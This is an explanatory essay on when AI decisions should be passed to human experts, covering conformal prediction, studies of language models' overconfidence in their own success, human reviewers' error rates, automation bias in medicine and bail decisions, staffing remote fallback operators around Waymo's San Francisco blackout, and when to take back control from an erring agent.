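*Conformal prediction*, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns almost any confidence score into a statistical guarantee. The AI gives a set of answers instead of a single one. To promise that the set contains the right answer 98% of the time, the agency could take 1,000 past cases, look up how much confidence the AI gave the right answer in each, and find the highest confidence level that 981 of those answers reached. (This is one more than 98% of the cases, to allow for their limited number.) In a new case, the set contains every answer that reaches this level. If the set has exactly one answer, the agency can let the AI decide. Otherwise, it can pass the case on.

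The guarantee holds no matter how poor the scores are, as long as the new cases come from the same source as the old ones. An AI with poor scores produces larger sets, so it passes on more cases.

However, the 98% is an average over all cases, so it could be 99.5% on easy cases and 92% on hard ones, which is no better than what the invented AI already achieves. The success rate can also be lower on the cases the AI keeps. Suppose the decisions are yes-or-no and a fifth of the sets contain both answers. Those sets can't be wrong, so all the failures fall on the other 80% of cases, where the error rate is 2.5%. Some versions give a separate guarantee for each group of cases, but the agency has to define the groups beforehand and have enough past cases in each. No version protects the agency if the law changes or fraudsters adapt, because new cases then no longer resemble the old ones.

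### How well language models predict their own failures

It is best to predict an AI's failure before it starts a task, when passing the task on wastes the least time and work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models can predict their own failures. They ran three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

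In the first experiment, each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks and separately tried to solve them. All the models overestimated their success rate, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. Overconfidence decreased steadily as the Claude models became more capable, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, each model received nine offers of work, one after another. A contract paid $1 for a correct program and cost $1 for an incorrect one. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before the next offer. On average, the models could solve half the tasks, so a model that accepted every offer could expect to earn nothing, the same as one that declined every offer. A model that could predict its results perfectly would earn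 an average of $4.50 over nine offers. Each model went through 512 such sequences.

Although the models could see their earlier failures, all of them still estimated their average chance of success at above 50% by the ninth offer. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless became more careful, accepting only about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and its profit stayed near zero. The improvement came mainly from accepting fewer contracts, since the models had barely become better at telling which contracts they would succeed at.

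Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates. Nearly all the decisions fitted a rule of accepting a contract if the stated chance of success was above some threshold. The decisions were also consistent with maximising expected utility, with some aversion to risk. So the models chose fairly rationally, but from estimates that were too high. An agency with such an AI should correct its estimates, or set the threshold from test results, instead of just telling it to be careful, since the prompts in this experiment already included instructions to think very carefully and learn from failures.

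The third experiment used 499 longer tasks that involved repairing real software. Ten models could take up to 70 steps, such as running a command, on each task, and estimated their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as a model became familiar with a task. Discrimination was significantly better at the end than after the first step in only four of the ten models. Models that reason at length before they answer did no better than the others.

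Models might defer more reliably than these experiments suggest. In the first two, the researchers had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. The estimates might have been better with reasoning. However, the contracts used only tasks that either all or none of the original models had solved, and borderline tasks would probably be harder to judge.

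### Newer models

Results from tests in 2026 are more mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models judge their own finished solutions to 100 difficult programming tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it had at least an even chance of settling. After an audit, 87 of them counted. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) measured models' confidence in their answers to questions, and *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) measured their confidence when naming the author of a text.

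| Test | Model | Average confidence | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (Kaddour and colleagues) | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Open conjectures (Khaitan and colleagues) | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |
| Questions (*Clean Scores*) | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 98% | about 82% |
| Naming an author (*Frontier models need only one text*) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
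| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 14% | 11% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 15% | 17% |

Many AI systems are still overconfident, but no longer all of them. *AgentTime* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its finished programs, typically by more than 10 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated its own. Small models seem to be worse. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to predict their success at command-line tasks. The large GLM-5.2 was 13 to 15 points too optimistic, and two much smaller models were 22 to 41 points too optimistic. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same as a human tester on the quality of its confidence, though there was only one such tester.

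An agency therefore has to measure the error in its AI's reported confidence on the agency's own cases, rather than lower that confidence by a standard amount. It has to measure the error again when it changes models.

Discrimination varied too. In the conjectures test it was 0.71, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ChatGPT settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance, but only 5 of the other 70, so its confidence was useless as a probability but still helped to show where to start. In the programming test, discrimination was only 0.51 to 0.58 when the models made their estimates after finishing the work. It was slightly higher for all three models when they made them before starting, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts a model from how hard the task was.

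Telling the models to look for bugs before judging a solution lowered overconfidence in every model. But it lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence about equally on good and bad solutions, so rescaling that model's original estimates would have worked better.

Sometimes a model's stated confidence gives no useful indication of whether it is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could recognise a teenager's writing, and this was true of five of them. An agency using such a model should look for another way to find the hard cases, such as by looking at the type of application or the amount of missing information.

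### Learning to defer

A threshold on the AI's confidence doesn't reflect how accurate the panel is on each kind of case. Suppose the AI and the panel both get 10% of one kind of case wrong, while on another kind the AI gets 3% wrong and the panel 0.5%. Passing the second kind to the panel saves €1,250 a case in errors. But any threshold that passes on those cases also passes on the first kind, where the AI is even less confident, and the agency would pay the panel €300 a case without reducing errors.

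*Learning to defer* avoids this by training a system on past cases that include the expert's decision as well as the right answer. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) gave the AI an extra output meaning "pass this to the expert". Their training objective leads to the best division of cases between the AI and the expert, given enough data. Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick (2022) showed that this design does not reliably estimate how likely the expert is to be right, and can produce values above 100%. Their alternative makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each possible answer and for the expert, which gives proper probabilities.

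Getting the training data is difficult. An agency whose panel has decided cases for years has plenty of decisions, but it still has to find out which were wrong. An agency without such records would pay €300 for every training case. The system also learns the strengths of particular experts, so it may need retraining when they leave. And the basic method assumes the experts have time for every case they receive.

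One of the best-known medical applications was CoDoC, which researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues published in 2023. It used past cases to learn at which confidence scores the AI was more reliable than the clinicians and at which it was better to defer to them, without retraining the AI. On old British mammograms, CoDoC would have reduced false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Because the study used past records, it could not show how clinicians would behave if they received only the cases the AI had passed on. The later MASAI trial tested a complete screening process with real patients, using an AI's risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan.

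### Testing the whole route

It follows that an agency should test the AI, the threshold and the people who receive the difficult cases together. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a procedure for this. They work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI systems. Their measure is

reliability = share the AI keeps × its success rate on those + share passed on × people's success rate on those

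For the invented agency this is 80% × 99.5% + 20% × 96% = 98.8%.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether a patient's kidneys had suffered damage within 48 hours of a scan. Each of 16 AI systems answered every question and stated its confidence. The researchers used half the questions to find the confidence threshold that would reach a target reliability with the least human work, then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system qualified only if even the low end of the statistical uncertainty range for its reliability was above the target.

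Two systems with nearly equal accuracy needed quite different amounts of human work. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to pass on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its successes from its failures. This ability, called discrimination, ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across the 16 systems and had almost no correlation with accuracy.

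Two of the other systems show how the procedure can prevent mistakes. GLM-5.2 passed on only 10.9% of cases and had a measured reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. It failed because the lower end of its range, 72.5%, was below the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, so there were few possible thresholds, and it could qualify only by passing on every case.

No people took part in the study, which is a major weakness. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the cases right, whichever ones the AI passed on. This resembles the agency's mistake of applying the panel's average to hard cases. They partly make up for it by calculating how accurate people would have to be on the passed-on cases for each system to qualify: at least 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A hospital could check whether its staff meet that threshold before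 relying on the system.

A target of 76% is also far too low for most high-stakes work, and higher targets require more evidence. If the agency wanted to show that its own route had an error rate below 1.5%, a test with 60 errors in 5,000 cases would be just enough. The panel would have to decide the hard cases in that test without knowing that the AI's easy ones had been deliberately left out, or at least under the same conditions as in normal work.

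### When the less accurate AI is the better adviser

An agency should sometimes prefer an AI that makes more mistakes, if its confidence discriminates better between right and wrong answers. Suppose another AI gets 3% of the agency's cases wrong, but all its errors are in the fifth of cases where it is least confident. If that fifth goes to the panel, which again gets 4% of them wrong, deferral costs €465 a case and the overall error rate is 0.8%. That is better than using the panel alone or deferral with the more accurate AI.

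Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a similar effect when an AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision. They showed 110 people short animations of coloured dots and asked which colour was the most common. Each participant answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their mind. They did this 100 times, and learned the right answer each time. The researchers had designed five AI advisers with different accuracy and discrimination:

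| AI's accuracy | AI's discrimination | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

The AI that was right only 55% of the time helped people more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time. Its confidence almost perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so people could follow it when it was confident and otherwise rely on themselves. If they had done this perfectly, and their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have been right about 81% of the time. When the confidence of an AI that was right 66% of the time carried no information, people could do little better than follow it every time.

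This works only if the person can do better than guessing. Li and Steyvers calculate that for someone who is just guessing, the more accurate AI is always the better adviser. The experiment also gave the winning AI a discrimination of 0.99, while the real systems in Chatrath and colleagues' test reached 0.71 at most, so the effect is probably much smaller with current language models. It is still a good reason not to choose between two AI systems on accuracy alone.

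People do not always make good use of confidence scores. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people visual puzzles together with the answers of an AI that was right 60% of the time. Participants who also saw the AI's probability for each option got 60.5% right. Taking the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and the person's answer otherwise, would have got 69.5% right. The researchers calculated this score from the same data after the experiment, and only 20 people were in that group, so the true advantage may be smaller.

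On logic questions from a law school entrance test, people who saw probabilities got 47% right, while those who read the AI's written explanation got 72.5%. An agency with a usable confidence score should probably assign cases based on the score rather than show it to staff and rely on them to interpret it correctly.

### Recommending an alternative

Many people use an AI directly, with no agency that could pass their case to someone else. The AI's answer is then the only place they might learn that a more reliable alternative exists.

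Developers' published guidance supports telling users when a panel would be more reliable than the AI for their case. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, from January 2026, asks the models to be open about how confident they are and to volunteer information the user would want. Someone with a hard case would surely want to know that a panel gets such cases wrong half as often as the AI. The constitution also asks the models to tell users what they can't help with, so that users can look for help elsewhere. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, asks them to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does.

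A useful recommendation would give the AI's error rate for that kind of case and name the alternative, with its error rate, price and waiting time. The error rates should come from tests, and whoever deploys the AI should put them in its instructions, because the AI's own estimate may be far too high. The user can then decide if a mistake would harm only them, but if it would harm someone else, the organisation should set the rule in advance, as the invented agency does with its threshold.

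Advice to consult a professional is little use if it comes with every answer, because it doesn't show which cases are doubtful. It also doesn't help someone who can't reach a professional. That person needs the AI's best answer, with a clear statement of how often such answers are wrong and which signs mean that waiting is dangerous.

An AI must also respond appropriately once it recognises that it shouldn't proceed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes problems that an agent can detect before it starts, such as missing information or unsuitable tools, from those that emerge only during the work. Depending on the problem, the agent should ask a question, warn of a risk and wait for confirmation, or refuse and explain why. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) describes a test in which an agent identified 54 of 64 obstacles to its tasks but met the strict standard for the whole response in only 26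 cases.

An organisation should therefore test whether the AI passes on hard cases as well as whether it recognises them. The invented agency could give its AI 100 hard cases and 100 easy ones and count how often it recommends the panel in each group.

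## People as reviewers and as fallback

Deferral leaves most of the AI's decisions unchecked, and it works only if the AI hands the right cases to people. An organisation may therefore want a person to review every decision, or at least to be on call when the AI fails. A reviewer has to spot a few wrong answers among many right ones, while a person on call may have nothing to do for days and then have to take over at short notice. The invented agency needs separate evidence for each job, because a panel that decides cases well may be poor at checking the AI's decisions, or too small to take over every case at once.

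### The error rate after review

A reviewer can let a wrong answer through or overturn a right one, so

error rate after review = AI's error rate × share of its errors missed + AI's success rate × share of its right answers overturned

Suppose the panel reviews all 10,000 of the agency's cases, catches 70% of the AI's 200 errors and overturns 0.5% of its right answers. The panel then misses 60 errors and adds 49 of its own, which leaves 109 wrong decisions, or 1.09%. At €5 per case for the AI, €300 per case for the panel and €50,000 for each wrong decision, the average cost per case is €850. The table shows how these results change with the share of errors caught, if the panel always overturns 0.5% of right answers.

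| | Errors caught | Final error rate | Expected cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 2% | €1,005 |
| AI with review | 30% | 1.89% | €1,250 |
| AI with review | 70% | 1.09% | €850 |
| AI with review | 90% | 0.69% | €650 |
| Panel alone | – | 1% | €800 |

If the panel catches only 30% of the errors, the agency pays €3 million a year to prevent 11 wrong decisions, and letting the AI work alone would cost less overall. The panel has to catch 54.5% of the errors for review to be worth its cost, and 75% for review to cost less than giving the panel every case. Below 24.5%, the panel introduces more errors than it removes. Organisations sometimes add a reviewer mainly to make a person answerable for each decision, but doing so does not by itself prevent errors.

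A panel that is right 99% of the time may catch only 70% of the AI's errors if the AI's answer sways it or if both struggle with the same cases. If the panel ignored the AI's answer in every yes-or-no case, and its errors were unrelated to the AI's, it would catch 99% of them. It would also overturn 1% of the AI's right answers, so the final error rate would be 1%, the same as without the AI. The panel can do better than that only if it can tell when the AI is right and its own answer is wrong.

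Reviewing a case could cost less than deciding it from scratch. If review cost €100 a case, the route where reviewers catch 70% of errors would cost only €650, though the route where they catch 30% would still cost more than the AI alone. But reviewers who work three times as fast will probably catch fewer errors.

Review can become harmful as the AI gets more accurate. If the AI's error rate fell to 0.5% and the panel still caught 70% of errors and overturned 0.5% of right answers, review would raise the error rate to 0.65%. An agency that improves its AI should therefore measure its reviewers again.

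The agency can measure how often the panel catches errors by planting some. If it slips 100 known wrong answers into the panel's work over a year and the panel catches 70, the 95% confidence interval for the share caught runs from about 60% to 79%. That would show that review is worth its price, but not whether the panel does better reviewing the AI's answers than working without the AI. The agency has to withdraw the planted answers before they take effect, and keep them rare enough that reviewers don't start looking for them.

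### What happens when the AI is wrong

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study in which the university's Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods examined how AI predictions change nurses' judgment. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed 10 patients and rated their concern about each one. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and lab results. In some conditions they also saw an AI's estimate of the percentage chance of an emergency, annotations that pointed to the relevant data, or both.

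The three researchers report in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that the ratings no longer separated the two groups, and a larger fall would mean that participants worried more about the non-emergencies than the emergencies. Some of the cases the AI got wrong had been easy for participants without it.

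Most participants were students, and these figures describe the AI's best and worst cases. With an AI that was right 98% of the time, the gains would probably outweigh the losses on average. But the losses would fall on the few patients the AI was wrong about, and those are the cases a reviewer is there to catch.

A German experiment measured more directly what share of errors people catch. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it worse as the experiment went on. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the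 last ten.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the AI's errors there. The sound and the picture of the heartbeat in that block also came from different recordings, which was a further warning sign. Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes.

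Review lowered accuracy in the first block too. The AI alone was right 90% of the time and physicians using it were right 81% of the time, so they must have overturned between about 10% and 21% of its right answers. A panel that caught 58% of errors and overturned 10% of right answers would raise the hypothetical agency's error rate from 2% to more than 10%. The agency's specialists are much more accurate than people judging a single heart sound, so this calculation doesn't predict their results, but it shows why it matters to measure how often reviewers overturn right answers as well as how often they catch errors.

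Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

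Other studies found much smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. Overall, the feedback helped both groups, although the AI performed poorly. People can also trust an AI too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians sometimes accepted wrong recommendations, but some also dismissed alerts or lost trust sharply after seeing an error, even when the AI was performing as expected.

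The results vary so much that an agency cannot take a figure for its own reviewers from any of these studies. The AI in the heart-sound and mammogram experiments was also wrong far more often than the agency's AI, and a reviewer who sees one error in 50 cases has less reason to stay alert than one who sees three in ten.

### When people and AI do better together

Review sometimes produces better decisions than either the person or the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for the conditions under which this happens in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which combines 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They express differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

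On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which the analysis includes, shows both patterns with the same AI accuracy:

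| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. The agency's panel is therefore a promising reviewer, since it errs half as often as the AI. Ordinary caseworkers, who get 3% of cases wrong in the invented example, are less promising. At €60 a case, they would need to catch 30.5% of the AI's errors to cover their cost if they overturned 0.5% of its right answers. But if they overturned 2%, they would add 196 errors a year, almost as many as the AI makes.

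Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step. Still, the two largely separate sets of experiments agree. As AI systems overtake people at more tasks, fewer reviewers will be better than the AI they check.

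### Testing review on real decisions

Researchers in a laboratory know the right answer to every case, but in real work the decision itself often prevents anyone from learning it. For example, a judge who requires an arrested person to deposit money before release (cash bail) never learns whether that person would have stayed out of trouble if released without a deposit.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way around this. They randomly choose the cases in which the judge sees the AI's recommendation, and make sure that the recommendation can affect the arrested person only through the judge's decision. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group, with these invented results:

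| | With AI's recommendation | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, no new crime | 600 | 620 |
| Released without bail, rearrested for a new crime | 100 | 110 |

With the recommendation, the judge wrongly released 10 fewer people. Because people were assigned to the two groups at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would commit no crime if released. The judge released 20 fewer of these people with the recommendation, and so must have imposed bail needlessly on 20 more. On balance, the recommendation led to 10 more wrong decisions. This difference can be calculated without knowing how many wrong decisions the judge made in total.

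The method gives a range for how well the AI would do alone. When the AI would have released someone on whom the judge imposed bail, the outcome of release is unknown, so the researchers calculate the AI's performance under the most and least favourable assumptions.

They applied this to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. The "AI" was the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring system based on a person's age and criminal history. Seeing its recommendation made the judge agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not significantly change the rate of wrong decisions. The scoring system alone would have imposed bail needlessly more often than the judge. The judge alone was clearly preferable if needless bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. The language model Llama 3, given the same information,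 was also harsher than the judge.

These are interim results from one county, and neither system represents the best AI of 2026. The method is more useful to the agency, which may also see outcomes only for the applications it approves. The agency could show the AI's answer to the panel in a random half of cases and compare the results.

### Which remedies worked

One popular remedy is to make reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer. Schlicker and colleagues assigned half of their participants to this order, and it did not help. In the last block, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The first group's unaided judgments did not get worse over the experiment, so these physicians often replaced a right answer with a wrong one after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgment fell faster than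 their trust in the AI. The researchers tentatively suggest that the 96% accuracy figure led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer may still provide useful data. If physicians are right 80% of the time unaided, they would agree in 74% of cases with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and in 20% of cases with one that is always wrong. A computer log of both answers would make that drop obvious, even if hardly any of the physicians noticed it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect such changes. Judging first may also help reviewers keep their skills, though it takes more time.

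Explanations have a mixed record. In the Ohio State study, annotations did not significantly change the effect of the AI's predictions, and Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed the annotations. The 2024 analysis found no significant benefit from explanations or from showing the AI's confidence, but in the 2026 update, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

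Asking reviewers to think about how far to trust the AI has not worked either. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a Japanese study, 10 physicians who did this correctly diagnosed 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for 10 who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first group's judgments about trust were right only 61.5% of the time, and the exercise can hardly help people who cannot tell when the AI is wrong.

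Telling people which answers were right looks more promising. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. In a typical study, participants handled 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any conditions with such feedback. When people received both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.3, though the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one alone (*g* = −0.31). This makes sense because people can learn which explanations to distrust only if they find out when the AI was wrong.

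The comparison is between different studies, and none assigned feedback at random, so another difference between them may explain the gap. But feedback is easy to try, because an agency that plants errors can tell reviewers soon afterwards which ones they missed.

The other promising remedy is to give people and the AI different parts of the task instead of having a person recheck all of it. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this in a planned way, too few for a clear result. In the 2026 update, some division of labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or the AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this, too, is only a correlation. The agency might have the AI check the documents and calculate the figures while the panel judges whether the applicant's account is credible.

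### Why people on standby are unprepared

People were the fallback for automatic systems in factories and aircraft long before modern AI, and the classic account is Bainbridge's paper on industrial plants. The operators she described had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Monitoring an automatic system is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cited wartime-era vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when events are rare. An automatic system can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if the designers chose the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to check those decisions in real time.

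Taking over from an automated system is hard for different reasons. Operators who no longer run the plant get out of practice and lose their sense of how it behaves, which they learn by controlling it and seeing the results. They also need to know what the process is currently doing before they can act sensibly. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

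Some recent evidence suggests that skills do fade. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres did without AI, before and after the centres began using it for other examinations. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the change and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

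Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control is impractical. A simulator helps with general strategies, but nobody can program it with unforeseen faults.

A person is an adequate fallback only if the system can stay safe for longer than the person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 278 metres in ten seconds. If its driver needs ten seconds to look up from a film and understand the road, the car has to drive that distance safely by itself. If it can't, it needs a way to reach a safe state without the driver, even if the manual tells drivers to stay attentive.

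### How many people a fallback needs

Remote staff can support many machines, but only if few of them need help at the same time. The average number of people at work on requests is

number of machines × requests per machine per hour × hours per request

Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines, each of which asks for help once every five hours, and a request takes one minute on average. The 200 requests an hour would keep 3.3 people busy, but the company needs more than that on duty because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and vary in length, a team of four would keep about two-thirds of requests waiting, and the average wait across all requests would be one minute. With six people, about 15% would wait and the average would fall to about three seconds, so six looks comfortable.

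Suppose something unusual happens across the whole city, and each machine sends six requests an hour. Answering the resulting 6,000 requests an hour would take 100 people. Six people can answer 360, so the backlog grows by 5,640 requests an hour.

The queue will not grow that long, because a machine that is waiting for an answer sends no further requests. The result is arguably worse, because most of the machines would stop working. About 600 of the 1,000 would be standing still after ten minutes, and eventually about 940, each waiting more than two and a half hours for a one-minute answer. This would happen even with no machine broken down and every member of staff working as fast as ever.

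The company could always keep 100 people on duty, but they would be idle 97% of the time. It could train other employees to help in an emergency, if they can start within minutes. Or it could make the machines need less help, and make sure that any machine that gets no answer can wait where it will do no harm.

### The San Francisco blackout

A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on Saturday, 20 December 2025, and left some of Waymo's robotaxis waiting for human help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service in the area, told its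 cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo said it had introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. With a larger fleet, they had become a hazard. Waymo did not say how many requests its cars had made, how many people were answering or how long the cars had waited, so outsiders cannot tell how far demand exceeded capacity.

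The event was foreseeable. The year before, Koopman and Widen had listed a power cut that darkens traffic signals among the possible causes of a fleet-wide failure. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, is mainly concerned with what a car does while it waits. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe state, he argues, it can properly count as a car that needs no human fallback. If it just stops in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in the lower category of automation, in which the system still depends on a person.

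Smith also speculated that, because some robotaxis were blocking others, staff may have had to free particular cars first. A system that treats each request separately could then make the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. He pointed out that a power cut could also bring down the wireless network, and then no number of remote staff would help. He and Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants.

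Waymo began sending its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and extend its training for police and firefighters. The first change mainly reduces the number of requests to staff, which is sensible because hiring for such a rare peak would be very expensive. But it also removes some human checks when the streets are least normal. Whether that is safer depends on how often staff had been correcting the cars, which Waymo did not publish.

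### When to take back control

The cars in the blackout asked for help, but an AI can also keep making mistakes without asking, and then a person has to decide when to step in. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) treats this decision as a problem of costs. Human control is more reliable but expensive, each handover has its own cost, and recent errors may be a sign of more to come. For example, a coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file and then draw more wrong conclusions from the result.

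They describe this with a *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

current error rate = normal rate + what remains of the increase from each past error

Suppose an AI agent normally makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error raises that rate by 0.5 an hour, with the increase halving every hour. Right after three errors in quick succession, the rate is about 1.6 an hour, 16 times the normal rate. After three hours without another error, it falls to about 0.29. A supervisor could reasonably take over after the three errors and hand control back several hours later.

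Yan and colleagues checked whether errors cluster in this way. In 78 recorded sessions of coding agents, which contained 52 errors, a model that took earlier errors into account predicted later ones better than a model that did not. The same was true of 9,017 decisions in a second set of tests. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and some of the error labels are provisional.

They then trained a program to decide when to switch between human and AI control, and how closely to check the work. In simulations, it did better than leaving either people or the AI in charge throughout. It became more likely to switch to human control after errors, and back to the AI after a period without them. The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the AI started in control, people were in charge 0.9% of the time if errors had half the assumed tendency to cause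 further errors, 46% at the assumed level and 74% at one and a half times that level. With the AI again starting in control, raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of the assumed level cut people's share of the time from 76% to 14%.

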